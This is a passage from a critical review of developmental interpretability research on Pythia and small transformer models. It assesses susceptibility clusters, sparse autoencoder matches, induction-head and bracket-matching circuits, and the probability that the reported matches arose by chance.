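The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In the published list, one cluster has no description and another is labeled "Not clear", but these are exceptions. To check the labels, Gordon and colleagues examined 30 random examples from each of twelve clusters. They chose some of these clusters at random, some for their wide variety of tokens, and others because they illustrated meaning or grammar well.

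In seven of the twelve clusters, including every one picked at random, more than 90 per cent of the examples fitted the theme. Only one cluster fell below 75 per cent. These scores leave out unclear examples. In a cluster of dashes, 25 examples fitted, two did not and three were unclear, so the score was 25 out of 27, or 93 per cent. Counting the unclear examples as failures would lower it to 83 per cent.

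Such consistency shows that the clusters are not random, but it is weaker evidence of structure in the model, because searching for a single token would also produce a perfectly consistent group. Many clusters are close to being such single-token groups. Gordon and colleagues measured the variety of tokens in each cluster by entropy, which is zero when all the tokens are the same. The average was 1.23, about the entropy of a cluster of two or three equally common tokens, depending on the logarithm used. Interpretability adds the most evidence in cases such as the quotation marks, where different tokens share a theme.

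### Matches with sparse autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the results of another method, sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active units out of a very large number. Researchers call these units features, and often find that a feature responds to a recognisable pattern, such as closing brackets in code.

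No autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so the study used a set that Lan and colleagues had trained on Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family. Each autoencoder converts a residual-stream vector of 512 numbers into 32,768 feature activations, most of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from them. The comparison covered three layers, so there were 98,304 possible features.

The matching procedure had four steps:

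1. Sample up to 30 tokens from a cluster, each with about 60 tokens of surrounding text, and run Pythia-70M on that text.
2. Rank the features by their average activation on the sampled tokens.
3. Call a feature "unusually active" on a token if its activation there is at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile of its activations in the surrounding text.
4. Accept the first highly ranked feature that is unusually active on at least 80 per cent of the sampled tokens.

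Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 per cent) had a matching feature. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often each matched feature was unusually active on tokens from 20 other clusters chosen at random. Almost all of these rates were below 5 per cent.

Luck cannot explain so many matches, even with 98,304 features to choose from. Under the percentile rule, a feature can count as unusually active at only about a tenth of the positions in a text. If the sampled positions had nothing to do with the feature, its chance of passing at 24 or more of the 30 positions would be about 3 in 10¹⁹.

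However, a feature may respond to the token itself, whatever its use. A feature active on every opening parenthesis would match C95 because all the tokens in C95 are opening parentheses. Its baseline would be low because few of the other clusters contain any. A feature could respond to every token in 25 of the other 509 clusters and still have an expected baseline below 5 per cent. A low baseline shows that a feature is not active everywhere, but not that it distinguishes one use of a token from another.

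The 50.8 per cent match rate lacks a baseline from groups formed by token identity alone. Researchers could build one by keeping each cluster's tokens in the same proportions and drawing new contexts at random from the Pile. C95, for example, would become 30 opening parentheses from any kind of text. If about half of these groups also matched a feature, the 50.8 per cent would be no evidence that susceptibilities find anything beyond token identity. If far fewer matched, the agreement would support the finer divisions by role.

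The published matches for parentheses are mixed evidence that the features are sensitive to role. In support, C95 and C349, which follow function names, match one feature, and the two multiple-choice clusters match another. However, C81 has no match, although its label is nearly the same as C95's, and the published results do not include how active the function-name feature is on the multiple-choice parentheses.

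A match also need not mean that the feature and the cluster capture the same pattern. One feature from layer 3 matches five clusters:

- the word "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem
- the variable v after "Let"
- the LaTeX command "usepackage"
- the letter D in the name of a code function
- part of an Enron email address

Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate. Several features are usually active on each token, but their method puts each token in a single cluster, so a token that belongs to two patterns may match a feature for only one of them. They say the comparison supports consistency between the methods but not a one-to-one correspondence.

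Using a different model limits the result further. If there is no match, that may only mean that Pythia-70M represents the pattern differently. A match shows that two models trained on the same text, with the same tokenizer, respond to similar patterns, but not which components of Pythia-14M are responsible.

### Replacing the posterior with Gaussian noise

Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the careful sampling of weights is necessary. Susceptibilities normally use weights that keep the model's loss low. The researchers removed this preference by setting nβ to zero, so that the weights varied around their trained values like ordinary Gaussian noise, and left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

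| | Usual susceptibilities | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Mean number of tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
| Average entropy of tokens in a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Opening and closing quotation marks | Separate clusters | No separation |
| HTML `<` and `</` | Clusters for both | One cluster for `</`, none for `<` |

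When each token is counted only once, the usual clusters cover about 64 per cent of the sample and the Gaussian ones about 21 per cent. The Gaussian clusters also contain less variety, so they are closer to sorting by token identity. The most useful result concerns quotation marks, which the usual susceptibilities distinguish by role and the Gaussian ones do not. This is evidence that the shape of the loss around the trained weights contributes information.

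The number of clusters is less informative. Even the cruder method finds 288, so a high count does not by itself indicate much internal structure.

The researchers report only one noise width. Without the loss constraining them, the weights can move further in directions that damage the model, and heavy damage might make all the components look alike. That would fit the larger first component in the table. A narrower Gaussian might separate the quotation marks better, so the test does not yet show how much of the advantage comes from the loss and how much from smaller disturbances.

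### Persistence in larger models

Gordon and colleagues also asked whether the same tokens stay together in larger Pythia models. They built a new graph from each larger model's susceptibilities and measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters in that graph. Conductance was well below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens had values near 1.

The test is fair in one respect, because the algorithm chose the clusters for their low conductance in Pythia-14M, not in the larger models. But random sets are easy to beat, because a set of opening parentheses would probably have lower conductance than a random set in any model whose components respond to token identity. As with the autoencoders, a better comparison would use groups with the same tokens in random contexts.

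The researchers then ran the clustering algorithm afresh on each model:

| Model | Clusters | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so a count of mechanisms should not fall as models grow. Most of the patterns in the larger models had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to many more modes may blur the clusters together. The first fits the sampling problem that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. All three imply that the number of clusters depends on the measurement as well as the model.

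The pattern that persists across these models could also be a property of the text. The models were all trained on the Pile, and Gordon and colleagues measured them on the same tokens. They describe the result as evidence that the clusters reflect structure in the data that larger models also learn to respond to. This is reasonable, but two models can respond to the same structure through different components.

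### The absence of a causal test

Gordon and colleagues report no ablation or patching experiment on any of the 510 clusters. In the abstract for their 2026 presentation at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they still relied on the autoencoder comparison for validation. No later publication appears to report such an experiment. *Patterning* changed training data and observed the effects on the induction circuit, but did not use these clusters. Hitchcock and colleagues tested a susceptibility prediction by retraining, but in a model of physical grids.

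The closest causal work on delimiters in the Pythia family is by Ji and colleagues, who searched Pythia-1B for a bracket-matching circuit without using any developmental signal. They gave the model artificial strings of nested brackets and identified 26 components that help it choose the next closing bracket. They also located the part of the residual stream in which some of these components record which brackets are open. Removing that information from the components' outputs reduced accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random information of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

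No cluster in Pythia-14M has this kind of support. The equivalent for C81 would be an ablation of particular components that harms prediction of parentheses after function names more than it harms prediction of parentheses before multiple-choice options.

Ji and colleagues then compared ablation with the local learning coefficient, a signal closely related to susceptibility. On the artificial strings, the two gave fairly similar rankings of the model's 144 components, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. So a signal related to susceptibility can agree with ablation on a clean bracket task and agree much less on the kind of text from which the clusters come. This doesn't show that the clusters are wrong, because the study did not test susceptibilities or clusters.

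## How typical induction heads are of learned mechanisms

Induction heads are a standard example in research on how neural networks work inside. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, use them as the case study in three separate chapters. But success on induction supports a claim about other mechanisms only as far as those mechanisms resemble it. Four measurable properties affect how well developmental signals, and the experiments that check them, are likely to work:

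- Abruptness of onset. A sudden change is easier to date, and to match with other measurements, than a slow one.
- Concentration in few heads. A signal measured head by head can pick out a mechanism only if some heads respond differently from the rest.
- Redundancy. If the remaining heads can make up for a missing one, ablating heads one at a time will miss the mechanism and count unfairly against a signal that found it.
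- Stability across seeds and training. Researchers can repeat a result in another seed or at another checkpoint only if the mechanism recurs there in a recognisable form.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers on a task that requires induction. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model has to give that character's label. Labels are reassigned at random in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time, because the model had learned only to guess between the two labels in the sequence. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

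To find out why, the researchers fixed some of the model's activations throughout training at the values a working circuit would produce, and let the model learn the rest. This technique, which they call clamping, shows which parts delay learning, whereas ablating a finished model shows which parts it uses. They identified three interacting sub-circuits: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching step and its copying step.

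When the researchers clamped everything except the copying part, the loss fell smoothly from the start. The matching part also learned fairly smoothly by itself. The long plateau and sudden drop appeared only when the parts had to develop together.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a product of three vectors, and single numbers show the same effect. Suppose a circuit's output is abc, its target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training then increases a at a rate proportional to

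(1 − abc)bc.

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as high. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, and all three speed up together once they begin to improve.

On this account, induction heads form abruptly because the mechanism's parts depend on each other, so other mechanisms whose parts are useless alone should form abruptly too. A head that learns common word pairs can lower the loss a little with each pair, so n-gram prediction is less likely to appear all at once. In the 3M model, n-gram prediction improved from the start of training, well before the induction heads formed.

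### Several heads for one job

An induction circuit is usually described as a pair of heads, but in Singh and colleagues' model, all eight second-layer heads behaved to some extent like induction heads. Ablating the strongest head lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and ablating any other had almost no effect. Someone who saw only the ablation results might conclude that none of the heads mattered much.

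The researchers therefore also tried the reverse, switching off all but one of the second-layer heads. The strongest head reached about 98 per cent accuracy alone, and the other seven together did about as well. The heads' contributions add up to more than the task needs. Three previous-token heads in the first layer were also redundant, and they supplied the induction heads in a many-to-many pattern.

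When the researchers left only one second-layer head active from the start of training, the model still learned the task, whichever head they chose, but it took longer. The extra heads are not necessary for learning the task, but seem to form because they speed it up.

This makes induction less localized than is usually thought, at least in a model with more heads than it needs and only one task. A language model uses its heads for many other tasks, and ablation revealed only two induction heads in the 3M model. Redundancy may therefore depend as much on the model as on the mechanism.

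### Induction heads that come and go

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked induction across up to ten training checkpoints in each of three much larger language models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The first two have about a billion parameters each. OLMoE has seven billion but uses about one billion for each token, a design called a mixture of experts.

The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, each containing a pair A B and ending with a second A. Xu's score for a head, measured at that second A, is

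attention to B / average attention to other positions,

and a head passes the screen if it scores at least 50. With about 250 other positions, passing takes roughly a sixth of the head's attention. This is a strict rule. In Pythia 1B, Xu repeated the calculation with randomly chosen targets in place of B, and 99 per cent of the scores fell below about 2.

Induction appeared early in all three models. At least three heads passed the screen by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, which is at most 2 per cent of training. The score of Pythia's strongest induction head, 4:4, rose from 3.9 to 172 between neighbouring checkpoints at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how sudden the change was.

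The heads that carried out induction then changed. Xu compared the heads that passed the threshold at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end. The overlap (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. There were so few heads that adding or removing one changes these figures a lot, but they stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100. OLMo only gained heads, while the other two models also lost some of their strongest.

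| Model | Head | Early induction score | Final induction score | Final role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 7:15 | 165 | 3 | Duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE | 6:1 | 156 | 1 | Duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE | 10:2 | 59 | 20 | Attention sink |
| OLMoE | 9:8 | 25 | 165 | Induction head |
| OLMo | 12:8 | 1 | 56 | Induction head |

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that attracts a large share of attention whatever the token is. Xu also applies the term to the heads that attend to it. These heads developed quite differently from induction heads. Their number grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and none stopped being a sink. Xu concludes that turnover is a feature of specialised computation. This conclusion seems too broad, because previous-token heads in Pythia and OLMo changed very little.

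How abruptly sinks form can also depend on the model. In OLMo, the share of heads acting as sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In Pythia and OLMoE, the share rose gradually.

### Whether the turnover is causal

A head can lose the attention pattern of induction and still contribute to induction, so Xu ablated the heads that lost the pattern during training. In Pythia, removing them soon after they formed lowered accuracy on the synthetic task by 10.2 percentage points. Removing them at the end of training, when all of them had become attention sinks, made no real difference.

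In OLMoE, ablating the heads that had dropped out, as a group at the end, still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, a large effect because accuracy on this difficult task was only about 4 to 5 per cent by then. The heads responsible had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence. Finding that occurrence is also a step in induction. Head 3:15 never scored above 1 on the induction screen, yet ablating it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The screen therefore includes some heads that will soon leave the circuit and misses others that belong to it.

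Xu also tested a developmental signal, the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a head's output varies in. In Pythia's head 4:4, it rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, long before the head passed the induction screen. It rose at or before that point in all ten induction heads Xu examined. But many attention sinks and general-purpose heads from the first two layers also have a high participation ratio throughout training. The signal is a good early sign that a head is specialising, but it poorly predicts what the head will specialise in. Testing only known induction heads would not have revealed this limitation.

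Each of these models was trained only once, so what happened to any particular head may be an accident of that run. The turnover makes induction a harder test for developmental signals in one respect than it first appears, because a list of heads that is correct at one checkpoint may be wrong at another. The validation in the 3M model compared susceptibilities with the heads present at the end of training, so this difficulty did not arise.

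### Stability across seeds

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied previous-token heads in four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott measured how strongly each head attended to the preceding token and recorded the highest value in the model. This value began to rise around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all the models. The average correlation was 0.99 between curves for different seeds of the same model, and 0.95 between curves for different model sizes.

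Trott concludes that these heads appear at regular times but not in regular positions. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

The timing does agree, but the correlations overstate how closely. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated. The highest value could also come from different heads at different checkpoints, and the curves would look much the same either way. Trott measured only attention and did not test whether the heads affect predictions in the same way.

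Trott also suggests that induction heads might recur more reliably than other mechanisms because researchers define them in terms of tokens and positions, which are what a language model works with, and because finding an earlier copy of a sequence directly helps predict the next token. If this is right, models might vary more in how they implement a mechanism defined in terms of grammar or document structure.

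Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across seeds without first deciding what the heads do. They trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model, with 50 seeds for most variants and five for the largest. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another seed with the most similar attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts. They averaged these similarity scores over all the other seeds, so a score of 1 means that every seed has an almost identical head.

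In one eight-layer model, the average stability score was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Part of the dip may come from the method, because heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours more, which makes a close match easier to find. But in deeper layers the unstable heads had more influence than others in their layer, so they are not just heads that do nothing. Training with the AdamW optimiser, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads considerably more stable.

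Bali and colleagues do not report which of these heads perform induction. In Pythia and OLMoE, however, Xu's induction heads are mostly in the middle layers. All four seeds of the 3M model have induction heads in the second layer, but the model has only two layers, so there are few places where they could form. A deeper model has many more possible arrangements, both for induction and for other mechanisms.

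### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues provide similar evidence about a second mechanism. They studied only bracket matching, but followed it through all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B.

The main test uses strings with four kinds of bracket, nested up to 16 deep. At the end of training, the model's top prediction is the correct closing bracket 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually allowed at that point. If it has to choose among the four closing brackets, it is right 86.0 per cent of the time.

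Using ablation, patching and related tests, the researchers assigned the circuit's 26 components to five stages:

1. Nine components in the first layer identify the current bracket.
2. Eight components update a record of which brackets are open.
3. Five attention heads read which kind must close next.
4. One MLP turns this into a prediction of a particular closing bracket.
5. Three MLPs in the last layers adjust the prediction.

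They fitted a set of directions in the residual stream to the information these stages pass on. Restricting the outputs of 24 components to those directions preserved 76.3 per cent of the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one, so the circuit accounts for much of the behaviour but not all of it.

It also plays some part in natural text, where removing the record of open brackets lowered accuracy from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent. That test covers only 177 closing brackets, and the researchers report no random-direction control for it.

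This mechanism looks much less concentrated than bracket matching in the 3M model, where ablation identified three Dyck heads. Some of the difference comes from which components are counted. Ji and colleagues include MLPs, which the 3M model lacks, and components that only identify each bracket. Xu's screen for induction counts only heads with one particular attention pattern. The numbers therefore do not show that bracket matching is inherently more diffuse than induction.

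The model's ability to complete brackets developed gradually, but information that helps with the task, the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, appeared early. On strings with two kinds of bracket, a linear function of the model's activations explained 3 per cent of the variation in this distance at the start of training, 56 per cent by step 2,000 and 68 per cent at step 143,000. Accuracy kept improving long after most of this information was available.

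The heads became much less redundant later in training. Ji and colleagues measured how far ablation reduced the score of the correct closing bracket relative to an incorrect one. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together reduced it by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the figures were 1.56 and 1.33. A researcher who ablated single heads at step 32,000 would have missed the group's effect, even though it was larger then than at the end of training.

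Like induction, bracket matching moved between heads during training, though its onset was less sudden. On strings with two kinds of bracket, head 7:4 made a clear contribution at step 1,000, 7:5 at step 3,000 and 7:2 at the end. By step 32,000, removing either 7:4 or 7:5 slightly improved performance. The number of components needed to recover 80 per cent of the model's preference for correct brackets fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end.

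### Developmental signals and ablation in Pythia-1B

With a circuit found by other means, Ji and colleagues could check whether developmental signals agree with it. They disturbed one component's weights at random and measured the average change in the model's predictions. For a small disturbance of size r, this change is approximately

r²A + r⁴B.

A, which they call the Fisher trace, is large if small changes to the weights alter the predictions a lot. B describes how the change in predictions departs from this simple pattern as the disturbance grows. They kept the disturbances small enough to leave the model's behaviour almost intact, which SGLD with standard settings had failed to do.

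The local learning coefficient is related to A but does not measure the same thing. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the steepness of the loss in different directions, the usual estimate, ignoring B, is

½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ),

where s is a setting chosen by the researcher. When s is small, the estimate is simply sA. When s is large, each steep direction contributes about ½ and each flat one almost nothing, so the estimate becomes a count of the directions that the loss constrains. A direction with sμ = 100 contributes 0.495. Making it ten times steeper raises this only to 0.4995, although its contribution to A grows tenfold.

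A third measure, the gain Fisher, is how strongly predictions respond when a component's whole output is scaled up or down slightly. The researchers compared changes in all three measures between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of zero-ablation. The table gives median rank correlations, adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. Those for the second and third measures are also adjusted for A.

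| Measure | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | Compared with the typical component's ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The last column shows that a component's Fisher trace follows the ablation effect of a typical component almost as well as it follows its own. The trace indicates when causal effects are changing across the model, but it is much less informative about which components are responsible. Ji and colleagues therefore describe most of the agreement as a shared trend.

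The count is more specific to each component, but it hardly tracks changes in ablation effects inside the circuit, where developmental interpretability needs it most. It tracks them fairly well outside the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that components in the circuit grow in importance along directions that are already constrained. Such growth barely changes the count, as the calculation with sμ = 100 shows.

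The gain Fisher agrees closely with ablation and is specific to each component. But scaling an output down by a few per cent is already a mild ablation, so the gain Fisher is not independent evidence. It could be a convenient substitute for the full ablation experiment.

The researchers also tested whether a signal could detect components working together. They measured how much changing one component altered the model's response to another, and compared this with the effect of ablating both. The association was weak but repeatable. In three independent sets of strings, the median correlation over 43 pairs from the circuit was between 0.14 and 0.16, against about 0.05 for control pairs.

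The weak agreement between the local learning coefficient and ablation on natural text depends heavily on how the disturbances to the weights are scaled. Ji and colleagues first scaled them to the typical size of each group of weights. When they instead disturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, the rank correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text, and to 0.86 on artificial strings. But a researcher studying an unknown mechanism would have no ablation results to show which scaling worked better.

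Signals closely related to susceptibility can therefore agree with ablation overall and still miss the growth of a particular circuit.

### Comparing the four mechanisms

Induction and bracket matching are more alike in billion-parameter models than the usual picture of two tidy induction heads suggests. Both move from one set of components to another during training, and both can involve redundant heads. Induction is therefore less unusual, which favours extending the validation result to other mechanisms. But researchers validated susceptibilities on an unusually simple form of induction, in a two-layer model at the end of training, so the similarity in larger models is weak support for trusting the signal there.

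There is much less to compare for n-gram prediction and spacing. "Unknown" in the table means the studies of the 3M and Pythia models do not provide a measurement.

| Mechanism | Abruptness of onset | Concentration in few heads | Redundancy | Stability across seeds and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Abrupt in small models; steep in Pythia 1B, at coarse resolution | One or two induction heads in each 3M seed; a few strong ones in larger models | High in Singh and colleagues' model; unknown in larger models | Present in all four 3M seeds; the heads change during training in larger models |
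| Bracket matching | Gradual in Pythia-1B, with one ingredient appearing early | Three heads in the 3M model; 26 components in Pythia-1B | High among Pythia-1B's first-layer heads in mid-training, low at the end | Components change during training; stability across seeds unknown |
| N-gram prediction | Begins early; abruptness unknown | Spread over most heads in the 3M model | Unknown | Some heads change roles in the 3M model; stability across seeds unknown |
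| Spacing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The final map recurs in four seeds, but the path to it varies; stability of the heads unknown |

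## How the cases were selected and how much agreement to expect

Susceptibilities have clearly picked out the heads behind only one mechanism in text, induction. How far this success generalizes depends on why researchers tested induction, how easily the match could have happened by chance, and how often susceptibilities would succeed on other mechanisms.

### The case for extending the result

Induction served as a positive control, a test on a case with a known answer. Passing it shows that the method can detect a mechanism, and there are good reasons to think it can detect others too.

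Baker and colleagues prove the formula for any measured quantity and any smooth change in the data distribution. A particular token enters the formula only through its own loss.

The estimates for different tokens also share their inputs, because the researchers draw one set of disturbed weights for each head and can then calculate every token's loss on it. If the sampler had drifted into badly damaged weights, the values for induction tokens would have been distorted too. There is little sign that Baker and colleagues tuned the sampler until the circuit appeared, since they took its main settings from the earlier study by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues.

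The control was also fairly demanding, because the contrast that identifies the induction heads accounts for only 0.39 per cent of the variance in layer 1. The method can therefore detect effects other than the largest.

Some interpretability methods fail a more basic check because they give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point this out for sparse autoencoders in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. It is also true of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to influence the output. Susceptibilities do better. Gordon and colleagues note that the average responses to patterns such as induction and delimiters are small at the start of training and then grow. In the 3M model, Wang, Baker and colleagues found little separation between token categories at step 900. The groups that appear later must therefore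 depend on something the model has learned.

These arguments support the measurement, but identifying new mechanisms also requires inferring that heads or tokens share a mechanism because they respond alike. Wang, Baker and colleagues defend this inference by comparison with genetics, where biologists infer that genes work together if their activity rises and falls together. They call this "guilt-by-association" logic. For neural networks, it is a hypothesis separate from the theorem about covariances, and it could hold for some mechanisms but not others.

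The number of heads involved is especially important, because the analysis that follows the formula favours concentrated mechanisms. Gordon and colleagues subtract each token's average across components before looking for clusters. Suppose a mechanism adds a total of 8 units to the susceptibilities of eight heads, divided equally among the heads that take part:

| Heads taking part | Effect on each | Sum of squares after subtracting the average |
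|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 56 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

An effect concentrated in one head is easy to see, but the same total effect disappears when all eight heads share it equally. In the 3M model, the first principal component similarly absorbs whatever the heads have in common. A mechanism spread evenly across the heads could still move its tokens along that component, but it would be hard to distinguish from the heads' general response. Although the formula has no term specific to induction, the method as a whole is better suited to mechanisms like induction than to diffuse ones.

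Baker and colleagues describe their result only as validation that "simple data analysis, in simple models, reveals simple patterns". They say it is an open question whether more complex analysis reveals complex structure in larger models.

### Choices that favoured induction

Researchers chose induction because they already understood it. Biderman and colleagues call induction heads arguably the most well-studied mechanism in large language models. A positive control has to be a known case, so the choice is reasonable. But mechanisms become well known partly because they are easy to find. Induction heads have a distinctive attention pattern and a large effect on predictions, and a few of them produce most of that effect in the 3M model. These properties should also help a signal that researchers measure head by head, so it was more likely to succeed on induction than on a mechanism picked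 at random.

The definition of an induction token narrows the test further by excluding spaces, newlines, common punctuation and common pairs of tokens. The test therefore left out the tokens in the spacing fin and the kind of highly predictable token that forms many of Pythia-14M's clusters, such as "://" after "http". Most brackets and some other formatting tokens could still count if they completed an uncommon repeated pair.

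A defender can reply that the exclusions affect only the labels. Baker and colleagues ran the principal component analysis on tokens of every kind, including spaces, and the circuit heads still separated from the others, so the exclusions don't undermine the result about heads. The description of the tokens is less secure, because a repeated space is labelled a spacing token whether or not the induction circuit predicts it. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether the component also responds to runs of spaces.

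The current-token head raises a different problem, because whether it belongs to the circuit is partly a matter of definition. Removing it from the list doesn't change the more important result, which is that the component picks out every previous-token head and every induction head. The current-token head also falls on the same side in all four seeds, although its position varies. This suggests that it has something in common with the circuit, though nobody has worked out what.

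Baker and colleagues obtained the clean division by analysing each layer separately. When Wang, Baker and colleagues combined the layers, the signs of the loadings no longer singled out the circuit, but the ranking of the loadings within each layer still did. They report the same pattern in the other three seeds. The combined analysis therefore still contains the information, but a reader without a list of the circuit heads would have been much less likely to notice it.

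Many of the researchers who labelled the heads later tested susceptibilities against those labels. They published the labels first, so they can't have fitted the labels to the susceptibilities, but they knew which heads to look for when they interpreted the components.

Unreported comparisons are a further source of bias. Wang, Baker and colleagues find that a streak of numeric tokens shows up only in the fifth principal component. Ablation had already linked head 1:0 to numbers and prices, but they do not discuss whether the fifth component singles out that head. The answer would add either a success or a failure to the record. Barez and colleagues make a related criticism, describing the evidence for the local learning coefficient as largely retrospective because researchers match changes in the coefficient to known events only after training. Matches are easier to find than misses when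 researchers can choose which events to compare.

### The probability of a match by luck

The relevant base rates are how often the signal would match a known mechanism by chance and the share of mechanisms on which it would succeed. If a chance match is very unlikely, the match on induction shows that the signal worked there, but it is little evidence of how often the signal works elsewhere.

For the 3M model's first seed, suppose the second component had picked out heads at random, three in layer 0 and two in layer 1. There are 56 ways to choose three heads from eight and 28 ways to choose two, so the probability of picking exactly the right ones is

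1/56 × 1/28 = 1/1,568.

This calculation takes the group sizes as given, treats the layers as independent, and assumes that every head in a layer was equally likely to be picked.

The researchers had 15 opportunities to find a match. They looked at three components in each layer, which can be paired in nine ways. The combined analysis and the analysis of whole training trajectories each add three more components. If every opportunity had the same chance of success, the probability of at least one match would be at most 15/1,568, or about 0.01.

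Leaving out the current-token head makes a lucky match easier. In the first seed, the two previous-token heads would only have to be among the three heads picked in layer 0. That has a probability of 6/56, which gives 3/784 overall. The same calculations for the other seeds are:

| Seed | Heads picked in layers 0 and 1 | Exact match to the full list | Match without the current-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
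| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1/1,568 | 3/784 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 1/224 | 1/32 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 1/224 | 1/32 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 1/1,568 | 3/784 |

If the seeds are independent, the probability of four exact matches by chance is about 1 in 123 billion, or about 1 in 70 million without the current-token heads. Both probabilities are low enough to rule out chance for practical purposes.

The calculation shows that the component tracks a real difference between the heads, but that difference could be something that merely accompanies induction. Heads are not interchangeable, and two induction heads resemble each other in many ways, so even a crude measure of complexity or attention might group them together.

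### The same calculation for brackets

The bracket result is much easier to obtain by chance. All three Dyck heads fall among the five heads with positive loadings on the third component. If the five were a random selection from all 16 heads, the probability would be

C(5,3) / C(16,3) = 10/560 = 1/56,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A match might also have turned up on any of three components and with either sign. Allowing for these six opportunities raises the probability to at most 6/56, or about 0.11, if each would have picked out five heads.

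This version ignores the fact that Baker and colleagues analysed the layers separately. Three of the five heads are 1:3, 1:4 and 1:5, and one is 0:7. The calculation by layer therefore depends on where the fifth head is:

- If it is in layer 0, the probability is 1/4 × 3/28 = 3/112.
- If it is in layer 1, the probability is 1/8 × 3/14 = 3/112.

The probability is about 0.03 in both cases, and multiplying by six gives about 0.16. Even that may be too low, because the third component was likely to separate the multigram heads from one another regardless of what they do. If all five places could go only to multigram heads, the probability for a single component would be 0.08, before allowing for other components or signs.

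The number of Dyck heads is also uncertain. The automated classification by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found exactly three, which is the right number to use here, but they say that the current-token head, 0:5, may also help to predict bracket patterns. If 0:5 were a fourth Dyck head outside the component's group of five, the group would contain three of the four. For one component, the probability that five heads chosen at random from all 16 would include at least three of the four is 276/4,368, or about 0.06. If 0:5 were instead the unnamed fifth head in the group, the group would contain all four, and the probability of that happening by chance would be 1/364.

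The bracket match is therefore suggestive at best. The tokens add some support, because closing brackets are prominent on the component and have the expected sign. But the calculations also leave out the researchers' freedom of interpretation. If the component had picked out a different set of five heads, the researchers could have looked for a match with dates, abbreviations or some other speciality from the ablation results.

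### What counts as independent causal evidence

Estimating the second base rate requires a list of trials, each with evidence that could have contradicted the signal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish claims by the kind of evidence behind them in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Observations can show that a component and a behaviour occur together. Interventions such as ablation and activation patching can show how changing the component affects behaviour on average over a set of prompts.

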